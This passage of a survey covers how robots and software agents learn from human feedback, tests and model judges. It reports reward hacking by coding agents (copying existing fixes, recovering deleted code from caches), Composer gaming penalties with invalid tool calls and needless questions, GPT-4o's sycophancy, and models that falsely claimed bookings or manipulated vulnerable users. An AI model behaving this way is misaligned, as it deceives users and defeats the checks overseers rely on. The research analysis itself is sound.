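HIL-SERL's training hours include the robot's own practice and planned pauses. The operator steered less as training went on, but still had to watch. Amin and colleagues don't report hours, but their 429 espresso episodes with corrections would have taken about 24 hours if each had run to the 200-second limit used in testing.

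For BEE, 90 attempts at hanging up a snack packet would take at most about an hour and a half, not counting the time between attempts. The corrections probably took less time than the demonstrations the researchers had already collected. There were 200 to 900 demonstrations per task, which would take roughly 2 to 15 hours at 30 to 60 seconds each.

Researchers increasingly report how often people intervene. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, measures this alongside success and speed on five real tasks. But an intervention rate includes only the time spent steering, and an operator who steers for 12% of the steps may still have to watch all of them.

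People also have to put things back between attempts. Luo and colleagues scripted some of these resets but did others by hand, for at least four tasks, including the timing belt. HIL-SERL's training times include the scripted resets but don't list them separately. Amin and colleagues write that their system still needs people for resets, labels and interventions.

Wear and safety are harder to measure. Zhao and colleagues mention hardware life as a reason to limit practice, but give no measure of wear. Luo and colleagues used a controller that limits how hard the robot can press, so that it could try random movements safely. The computer it assembled still started up afterwards, which is reassuring about the parts but does not measure the risk to a person nearby. Judging imagined behaviour, as in Kazantzidis and colleagues' driving game, avoids dangerous trials, but a robot that handles cables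 or cloth would need a world model that predicts contact and bending accurately.

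## Software agents that learn from tests, model judges and users

A software agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser or a code editor. Its attempts are cheaper and easier to repeat than a robot's, and a program can check the results of many software tasks. Since 2025, most training of software agents has relied on such checks, so human feedback now plays a smaller role even within language-model research. One of the first browsing agents, however, learned almost entirely from people.

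### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to research questions on the web. The model received each page as text and responded with a command, such as to search, follow a link or quote a passage. After at most 100 commands, it wrote a paragraph-length answer that cited the passages it had quoted.

People supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of browsing and about 21,500 comparisons between two answers to the same question. Raters could use the citations to check whether an answer had support without researching the subject themselves. They compared only the finished answers and their references, so the reward model gave each episode a single score at the end. This kept the rater's job as simple as it was for InstructGPT, but the score did not show which searches had helped.

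The best version of WebGPT imitated the demonstrations, produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. People preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Choosing the best of 64 beat plain imitation in 68% of comparisons, while reinforcement learning beat it in 58%, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that browsing is unpredictable, so it helps to visit many sites and choose an answer afterwards. They also suspect that reinforcement learning exploited the reward model's mistakes more than choosing the best of 64 did.

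The WebGPT paper warns that training a model on human ratings of its answers encourages it to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence. The paper reports early signs of this in answers that accepted a question's assumptions. A rater who sees only the quoted passages cannot know what the model read and left out.

### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward replaces the rater with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The approach keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 for any other. For a maths problem, the check compares the model's final answer with the known one.

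*DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, describes a first version of the model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason about maths, code and logic from just two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. The developers avoided reward models for these tasks because they had seen language models exploit them in large training runs.

R1's learning algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. The advantage of attempt *i* is

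$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts at a problem pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that comparing attempts in this way can show which strategies work even though individual steps aren't scored.

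Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, names RLHF as the main focus of language-model development in 2022 and verifiable rewards as the focus in 2025. Karpathy complained in 2024 that RLHF was barely reinforcement learning. In December 2025 he wrote that training on verifiable rewards had become a major new stage of building a language model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Human feedback kept a smaller role. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, says that the model's last training stage added preference-based rewards for helpfulness and safety.

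Researchers then applied the method to agents, usually rewarding only the final answer or the completion of the task, according to *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026). Tests for coding agents can come from the history of software projects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a system that builds tasks from changes programmers have already made on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It separates each repair from the tests that came with it and restores the faulty code for the agent to fix. A task enters the training set only if its tests fail on the faulty code and pass once the original repair is applied.

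Tests are cheap and, unlike human judgements, do not go out of date, because a test suite can grade whatever the policy produces next. However, a better policy may also find ways to pass the tests without completing the task.

### What tests miss

The Qwen Team found coding tasks whose tests were unrelated to the written request, and others whose tests accepted only answers that repeated the original programmer's typo. The team's agents also took shortcuts, such as retrieving the existing solution, which one model did in 4.3% of its attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

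The team then added a monitor that inspects each attempt's commands and penalises shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with a shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But these figures rely on the same monitor to detect shortcuts, so a passing attempt whose shortcut it missed would be counted as passing without one.

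Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had similar trouble training its coding model, Composer. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a working program and was rewarded for passing the program's tests. In one case, the model recovered the definition of a deleted function from a leftover cache file.

Many real requests are also too vague to test well. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public coding benchmarks with requests from Cursor's own engineers. The engineers' median request was 390 characters long and needed changes to 181 lines of code. The public benchmarks had median descriptions of 1,185 to 3,055 characters, and the solutions in two of them changed only 7 to 10 lines. A short request for a large change usually has several good solutions, and tests written for one may reject the others. Programmers also care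 about readable code and clear explanations from the agent, so Cursor added separate rewards for style and communication.

A passing test is also a poor measure of individual steps. An agent may call a tool that does not exist, recover, and still get the full reward when it finishes the task hundreds of steps later. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of such a mistake, for example a list of the available tools. It then trained the model to behave the same way without the hint. This method corrects a single step, but somebody has to decide which behaviour to correct with a hint.

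### Model judges of computer use

On websites and desktops, developers have to write a separate check for almost every task, and some tasks have no result that code can check. Researchers therefore use model judges, as they do for robots. In *WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a team at Apple built thousands of practice websites by recording real ones and having a coding agent write new ones. GPT-4o judged each attempt from the screenshots, the agent's actions and a list of criteria for the task. If it attributed a failure to the website, the attempt did not count.

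The judge agreed with people 88% of the time. Training with it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on one set of live websites from 28.6% to 39.2%, although another model judge measured that result.

A single agreement rate does not show whether a judge's mistakes are mostly too harsh or too generous. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested which kind judges make more often, using 1,019 recordings of agents operating websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each recording, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. A harder subset of 284 recordings consists mostly of those the three labellers disagreed on. Every judge saw the agent's written reasoning, its actions and its last five screenshots.

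| Judge | Accuracy, all recordings | Failures caught, all recordings | Accuracy, hard subset | Failures caught, hard subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 86.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of the 27 judges. But 70% of the hard recordings are failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have matched its accuracy on those recordings. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as complete.

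A judge's mistakes in accepting failed attempts matter most when the agent is weak. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts and GPT-4o judges them with its error rates on the full set, 43% of the attempts it accepts would be failures, and training would reinforce them. With Claude Opus 4.8, the figure would be 22%. Kar and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the screenshots and specific criteria, so their judge may have been more reliable than these error rates suggest.

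The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of what it had done. When Sun and colleagues removed the written reasoning and actions, average accuracy fell by 7.2 points and almost 23% of verdicts changed. Showing a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. An agent that wrongly claims success at the end is therefore likely to be judged successful.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on the instruction and a video of the screen, without the agent's account of its work. To get more examples of failure, they paired recordings of successful work with instructions that did not match them, much as RoboReward's developers had done. The judge was right 84.7% of the time on their benchmark, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2, but it cannot detect an error that never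 appears on the screen.

Combining judges has had mixed results. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by a team at Tencent, contains 272 recordings and 346 individual steps that experts labelled. Its most reliable method requires a unanimous verdict from models given different prompts. For whole recordings, verdicts of success were correct 89.8% of the time and verdicts of failure 93.3% of the time. For individual steps, the figures fell to 81.7% and 85.1%. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among the three best judges scored only about a point higher than the best judge alone, because strong judges tended to fail on the same recordings.

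The best judges are also expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 to judge all 1,019 recordings, or nearly $100,000 per million attempts. Sun and colleagues used strong judges to label a large collection of recordings, kept those on which the judges agreed, and trained smaller models on them. Their 35-billion-parameter model reached 85.6% accuracy at a small fraction of the cost. The strongest judges in the study date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

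Judges of code have other weaknesses. When the Qwen Team had a judge score web pages from screenshots and source code, the model in training learned to write longer code, which raised its scores. A judge that received recordings of a program clicking through the finished page avoided this problem. For whole software projects, the team had an agent write a list of requirements and test each project against it. Early versions of the agent sometimes repaired the code before grading it. After several revisions, it picked the best of up to four projects in 67% of cases.

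### A new model every five hours

Cursor also trains Composer on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a training system can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. Training on real use avoids having to simulate either.

Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current model. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, which the training system uses to adjust the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version if it shows no serious decline on a set of tests. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the feedback is about the version being trained. Such short cycles are possible only because Cursor has enough users to supply feedback all day.

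The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error. Some of the drop in dissatisfied messages may have come from shorter delays rather than better code.

When a user keeps an agent's edit, that is better evidence of quality than a click on a thumbs-up button, because keeping bad code causes the user problems. But users may also keep a bad edit because they didn't notice the fault.

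Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as bad examples. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward because this behavior would otherwise have sharply reduced the number of edits.

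DeepMind's Playhouse agents had no reason to ask questions, while Composer's reward made questions attractive even when the request was clear.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users, who want their work done and will object if it is not. That is probably true of failures users can see. But Cursor discovered through monitoring that the model was asking too many questions, and a user who gets one unnecessary question has little reason to suspect a fault in the reward.

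### Learning from complaints

Users rarely score an agent, but their next message often shows what they thought of its work. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 records of senior software engineers at their company using a coding assistant. A language model labelled each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. It had to cite the words that supported its label, and to choose "neither" in doubtful cases.

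Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers mostly moved on to the next job. A system that learned only from praise would therefore have little to learn from, and if it also treated silence as approval, it would reward faults that nobody had noticed.

The team compared three ways of training on the labelled work. The first, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate all the assistant's work regardless of label. The second gave approved work a weight of 1.2, neutral work 1.0 and rejected work 0.8, so the model still learned to imitate rejected work, but less strongly.

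The third method, Span-KTO, can make rejected work less likely. It builds on KTO, which learns from single approved or rejected outputs and so does not need two responses to the same prompt. The whole of the assistant's work between two user messages forms one span *S*, with the score

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The score is positive if the policy has become more likely than the reference model to produce that work. Training compares it with *z*, a running average of recent scores:

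$$\text{loss}(S) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if the user approved}\\ -\lambda_l\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z - r(S))\big) & \text{if the user objected} \end{cases}$$

Suppose β and both λ constants are 1, and a rejected span's score is 1 above the average. The loss is −0.27. If training makes the span less likely and lowers its score to 1 below the average, the loss falls to −0.73. The model also continues to imitate neutral spans in the ordinary way.

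On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the model solved 54.2% of tasks after ordinary fine-tuning, about 55% with the weights and 59.8% with Span-KTO. On the company's own benchmark, Span-KTO raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. The weights were hard to set. Giving rejected work no weight lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because rejected attempts still contain many sensible steps.

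These gains show that users' reactions contain information that helps an agent write working code. The researchers measured the new agent mainly with tests, so it is unclear whether users liked it better. All the feedback also came from professionals who could recognise a bad repair, unlike most people who ask an agent for a program.

Ordinary chatbot users also complain more than they praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with some form of feedback in 26.5% of their messages and expressed satisfaction in 1.25%.

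Jin and colleagues, at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used this material in two ways. In the first, a model rewrites its answer in response to the user's complaint, and DPO trains it to prefer the new version. In the second, the model summarizes what each user tends to like, and a reward model uses the summary to rank 64 possible answers. The second method therefore also works for users who have not commented on a particular answer.

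Both methods improved personalisation and the ability to follow instructions. But the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with answers from the smaller model they were training, Llama 3.1, and kept the users' original messages. A complaint could therefore refer to a fault that the new answer did not have. A separate experiment raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but its users were simulated. Both experiments involved written answers, so they provide little evidence about judging a long series of actions.

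### Flattery and manipulation

Users can reward an answer because it pleases them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

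Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, partly because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Such a trial is a poor safeguard against flattery, since people who favour flattery in training data will probably favour it in a trial too. Cursor's comparison of versions has the same weakness in principle, though programmers find out fairly soon whether code runs.

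A model can also learn to mislead the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to claim it had made a reservation when the booking system had failed. In another, a model acting as a therapist encouraged harmful habits in users who rated that encouragement highly.

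Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. Average satisfaction scores or random checks of conversations could easily miss this. Filtering the training data with a model judge helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The experiments show that a model can deceive users without being told to. Language models played the users, so the experiments do not measure how often real people would reward such behaviour. The false booking also involves the kind of error that Sun and colleagues' judges made most often, which was to accept an agent's claim that it had finished.

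### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made a broader argument against human ratings in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to "human prejudgement", in which a person rates an agent's proposal without seeing the result of acting on it. They argue that an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate.

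Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure consequences in the world, such as exam results, energy use or a person's heart rate. People can still provide these rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

By this standard, the important difference is when a person judges, and this varies widely in human feedback. WebGPT's raters compared answers they never had to use. Cursor's users keep or delete code after trying to work with it. The Playhouse raters were in between, since they saw what the agent had done but had not asked for it themselves.

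The main reply is that someone must still choose which consequences to reward. An agent that maximises exam results may teach only what is in the exam, and one that maximises sales may mislead customers. Cursor's rewards came from real use of its product, but the way the company combined them favoured needless questions. The thumbs-up ratings OpenAI used were also a real consequence of GPT-4o's answers.

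Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection. They suggest that a user could state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a network could then choose and combine measurements to serve it. If the network chose badly, the user's later feedback would correct it. This would still need some human feedback, but it might need much less than rating every action.

The feedback would also have to come from the right person, since no sensor can detect whether the cup robot's owner minds a cup passing over a laptop.

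## Testing agents on tasks that have no score

Researchers use a programmed reward function both to train the agent and to check whether their latest change helped. On a task without one, human feedback can guide the training, but researchers still need people to watch the results whenever they want to know whether the agent has improved. DeepMind had people judge every attempt at 162 test scenarios in its simulated house. Researchers who want quick answers have a strong reason to choose a task that a program can score.

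The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 set tasks in the video game Minecraft that had no score. The 2021 proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues), argued that an agent can do well on the usual benchmarks without learning what people want. For instance, a simulated hopping leg has to start again when it falls over, so an agent that receives the same reward at every step learns to keep the leg upright. This alone earns about a third of an expert's score.

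Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, pointed out another problem in a newsletter. Researchers often adjust a method's settings by checking the true reward, which they could not do on a real task, so their results may be too optimistic. The same concern applies to B-Pref. Shah also explained that BASALT needed human judges because a program that could grade the agents could also train them, which would give the task a reward after all. The organisers considered grading agents with the game's internal data, which entrants could not use, but they could not think of tasks suited to this that they liked as much.

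### Four tasks in Minecraft

The BASALT tasks are set in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks and build whatever they like. Each task came with a short English description and recordings of people doing it. The table shows the 2022 versions, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues describe in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023).

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit | Comparisons that judges called a draw |
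| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface | 3 minutes | 28% |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes | 31% |
| Animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of the same kind beside a village house | 5 minutes | 44% |
| Village house | Build a house in the style of the village, then give a tour | 12 minutes | 44% |

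Judges watch videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world, then pick the better one or call a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, turns these choices into a rating *x* for each agent. The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale:

$$\hat x = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 1)}$$

Here μ is the average rating on the task and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If the average is 20 and σ is 4, an agent rated 23 scores 0.75. The lower limit of 1 prevents tiny differences in rating from becoming large differences in score when all the agents behave alike. An agent's final score is its average over the four tasks. Since the scale depends on which agents took part, scores from different years are not comparable.

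Judging cost about $100 per submission, so the organisers of the MineRL BASALT competition planned to pay for it only at the end. Until then, entrants in 2021 had a public leaderboard based on comparisons by volunteers and other entrants. The leaderboard received too few comparisons, and *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the final ranking was completely different.

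Thirty-seven teams entered BASALT in 2021 and made 271 submissions. MineRL Diamond, a sister competition whose tasks had programmed rewards, received 1,190. Diamond had more registered participants (about 450, compared with about 300 for BASALT), but it also received more submissions per participant (2.6, compared with 0.9). The organisers suspected that the lack of a score was one cause, because entrants found it hard to tell whether a change had helped. They also blamed a confusing submission system and the difficulty of the tasks.

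The competition grew in 2022, when 63 teams made 504 submissions. Milani and colleagues attribute part of this growth to a new introductory track. Unlike the main tasks, which had no score, this track gave agents a programmed reward for working towards a diamond shovel.

### What the winning teams built

The 2021 winner, KAIROS, combined scripts with two networks. One network learned from about 82,000 hand-labelled images to recognise things such as caves and water, and the other copied how people moved around. The second-placed team's agent learned only from demonstrations.

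The third-place team, NotYourRL, did train a reward model, but it ran short of time to collect human comparisons and used rules to label pairs of clips instead. For example, a clip of a person playing always ranked above a clip of the agent, and a later clip ranked above an earlier one. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, yet training on it did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour, so the team left it out of its final entry.

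For 2022, the organisers supplied a behavioural cloning baseline and a better starting point, OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) model, which had learned to play Minecraft from online videos. Teams had to be able to train agents for all four tasks within four days on a single graphics processor, an Nvidia Tesla K80, using at most 10 hours of human feedback. After the deadline, 65 crowd workers who had passed a test of basic Minecraft knowledge supplied 3,049 valid comparisons.

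| Agent in 2022 | Approach | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two expert humans | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | Scripts and trained detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copying from the most similar recorded moment | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Improved behavioural cloning | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and preference learning | −0.36 |
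| KABasalt | Imitation and preference learning | −0.38 |
| Random actions | – | −1.35 |

The team GoUp noticed that every task required the agent to walk around, find the right place or object, and then do the job. A fine-tuned version of VPT controlled the walking. To find targets, the team labelled more than 25,000 images and trained networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts handled much of the rest. To build a house, for example, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors, and used the screen image to line itself up.

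UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation and copied the actions that followed. It searched again after about six seconds, or sooner if the two situations became too different. This method was better than GoUp's at finding caves. The third team, voggite, gave more weight to rare but important actions. The 2021 baseline had trouble with such actions. It learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually didn't make one, presumably because pouring water is a tiny fraction of what people do in the recordings.

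### Why preference learning did poorly

KAIROS and KABasalt both set out to train reward models on people's comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had done. KAIROS had won in 2021 with scripts, but in 2022 it chose to follow the competition's intent. Both teams won research prizes for their ideas.

The two entries scored slightly below the baseline, but the gaps of 0.04 and 0.06 are probably noise. The top three scores in 2021 ranged from 0.55 to 0.67, and the organisers thought a repeat might rank those teams differently. Each entry also beat the baseline on at least one task. The gap between the two entries and GoUp is more than a point, which is much less likely to be noise.

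Ten hours of feedback is very little for tasks this long. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 273 hours of work for the 3,049 final comparisons, or about 5.4 minutes each, partly because judges also answered detailed questions. At that pace, 10 hours allows about 110 comparisons, or 28 per task. Christiano and colleagues had used 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to run. Short clips would be quicker to compare but could not show a whole house.

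Teams also had limited computing and tools. Four days of training left one day per task. At the game's normal speed, that is enough for 120 full-length attempts at building a house, though a team could run several copies of the game at once. KABasalt also had to get standard reinforcement learning software to work with VPT, which had an incompatible interface.

Comparisons can only favour behaviour that the agent already produces sometimes, so more time would not have removed every obstacle. If none of an agent's attempts includes a wall, picking the better attempt cannot teach it to build a house. VPT could move around the Minecraft world, but the 2022 agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. Unlike GPT-3, VPT apparently started without enough of the skills its tasks required. GoUp's scripts supplied those skills directly.

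The scores are therefore weak evidence about how well preference learning would work with a more capable starting policy and hundreds of hours of feedback. They do suggest that a team with little time was better off programming the parts of a task it understood. But GoUp knew the four tasks in advance and had months to prepare. A script for building village houses doesn't help with a different task, and the cup robot's owner needs it to handle new requests without waiting for someone to write a script for each one.

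### Reusing the judgements

The organisers had hoped to run BASALT every year with harder tasks. After the second competition, they turned it into a standing benchmark, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD). It contains 13,928 videos (361 hours) of people doing the tasks, along with the 3,049 comparisons from 2022. The comparisons cover 17 agents, including the two human experts, who co-wrote the paper. No trained agent outperformed the humans on any quality the judges considered.

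According to the judges' detailed answers, GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as people did, but it chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. A program that only checked for flowing water would have missed these differences and rated the agent nearly as good as a person.

BEDD lets researchers compare a new agent with recordings of the old ones without paying people to judge all the old agents again, but people still have to judge the new one. The original agents appeared in an average of about 360 comparisons each, so matching that number would take about 32 hours of work every time someone wanted a reliable result.

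For quicker tests, BEDD adds the diamond shovel task, which has a programmed reward. It also suggests counting mouse clicks and movement keys as rough signs that an agent is building or exploring. Milani and colleagues warn against training on these counts because an agent could easily exploit them.

### People compare robots

Researchers now use similar comparisons to test robots. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies on the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses any task, arranges the objects and runs two policies one after the other, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better policy and explains the choice. Evaluators earn a credit for each comparison, which they can use to have their own policies tested.

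The evaluators made 612 comparisons. They regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved more quickly or confidently. Checking only whether the robot finished the task would miss this difference.

Letting evaluators choose the tasks complicates the ranking. Two robots that both fail at a hopeless task reveal little about which is better, but the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula makes no allowance for difficulty. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden groups of tasks:

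$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_t \nu_t\; \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big)$$

Here ν_t is the share of comparisons in group *t*, and τ_t is the group's difficulty. θ is a policy's general ability, and ψ adjusts it for groups that suit the policy well or badly. Each term in the sum is the chance that A succeeds and B fails. Suppose A's ability is 1, B's is 0, and ψ is 0 for both. At difficulty 0, A alone succeeds in 37% of comparisons and B alone in 13%. At difficulty 5, these figures fall to 1.8% and 0.7%, because both policies nearly always fail.

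To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task and scored their progress, for a total of 4,284 attempts. RoboArena's ranking matched the order of the average scores better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check favours RoboArena somewhat, since its ranking and the average scores came from the same tasks and evaluators. The results also do not show how often two evaluators would have preferred the same policy, because only one evaluator judged each comparison.

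In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) expanded this approach to four kinds of robot, with up to 30 full-time operators. They ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI agents, none of which had been trained for the specific tasks. The general-purpose agents did about as well as the specialised robot models, but no system completed open-ended tasks reliably.

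In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues trained the specialised models on 100 demonstrations of each task. Which model did best depended heavily on the robot. Across the robots, the model rankings had a Kendall's *W* of 0.24, where 1 means that all rankings agree and 0 means that there is no agreement. On the humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks, so a test that recorded only success would have scored them all at zero, but their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

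### How many trials a ranking needs

Most robotics research uses far fewer trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number at 20 to 30 per policy. If one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and researchers test each 25 times, the worse policy will have the higher success rate in about one comparison in five.

Ranking several policies adds chances for error because the order of each pair could be wrong, and seven policies form 21 pairs. To keep the risk of any mistake below 5%, the simplest method splits that risk equally, which leaves each pair only 0.24% and requires many trials. Once AnyRank has settled the order of one pair, it reassigns that pair's share of the risk to the undecided pairs. It also uses the results so far to choose which policy to test next. On data that included RoboArena's, it needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than earlier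 methods with a similar guarantee.

RoboArena's method offers no such guarantee. Atreya and colleagues found that about 100 comparisons already gave a good ranking, but Badithela and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry rankings can have high error rates when trials are few. Choosing which policies to compare next can reduce the number of comparisons needed. In RoboColosseum, this reached about 90% agreement with the full ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing pairs evenly took about 1,000.

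Large samples take much less human work to evaluate with a programmed score. *RoboDojo* (2026) tests 30 robot policies in simulation against fixed success criteria. Three expert operators, steering the simulated robots through virtual reality headsets, met the criteria 76% of the time on average, which gives the benchmark a human reference that does not depend on which policies took part. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo, with 2,100 attempts per model. People comparing those attempts in pairs at the pace of BASALT's judges would have needed about 190 hours. Researchers who want to test each new model soon after its release will find it hard to justify that much human work when a benchmark can score the attempts automatically.

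### From test results to training data

Researchers also train reward models on these human judgements. RoboReward's training data included RoboArena's progress scores, but these were not enough to train a reward model that was accurate more generally. Lee and colleagues trained one version of the smaller RoboReward model on RoboArena and successful demonstrations from other robots, without any artificial failures. On new RoboArena recordings, its average error was 0.80 points, close to the full version's 0.81. Across the whole benchmark, its average error was 1.45, compared with 0.85 for the full version. RoboArena contains real failures, but only from one type of robot arm.

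Using test judgements for training can also make the test less reliable. Atreya and colleagues warn that policies may eventually become good at winning RoboArena comparisons without becoming equally good at useful work, though they consider this less likely while robots still fail so often. RoboReward learned only from the progress scores, so it could not learn which robot evaluators preferred when two had made equal progress.
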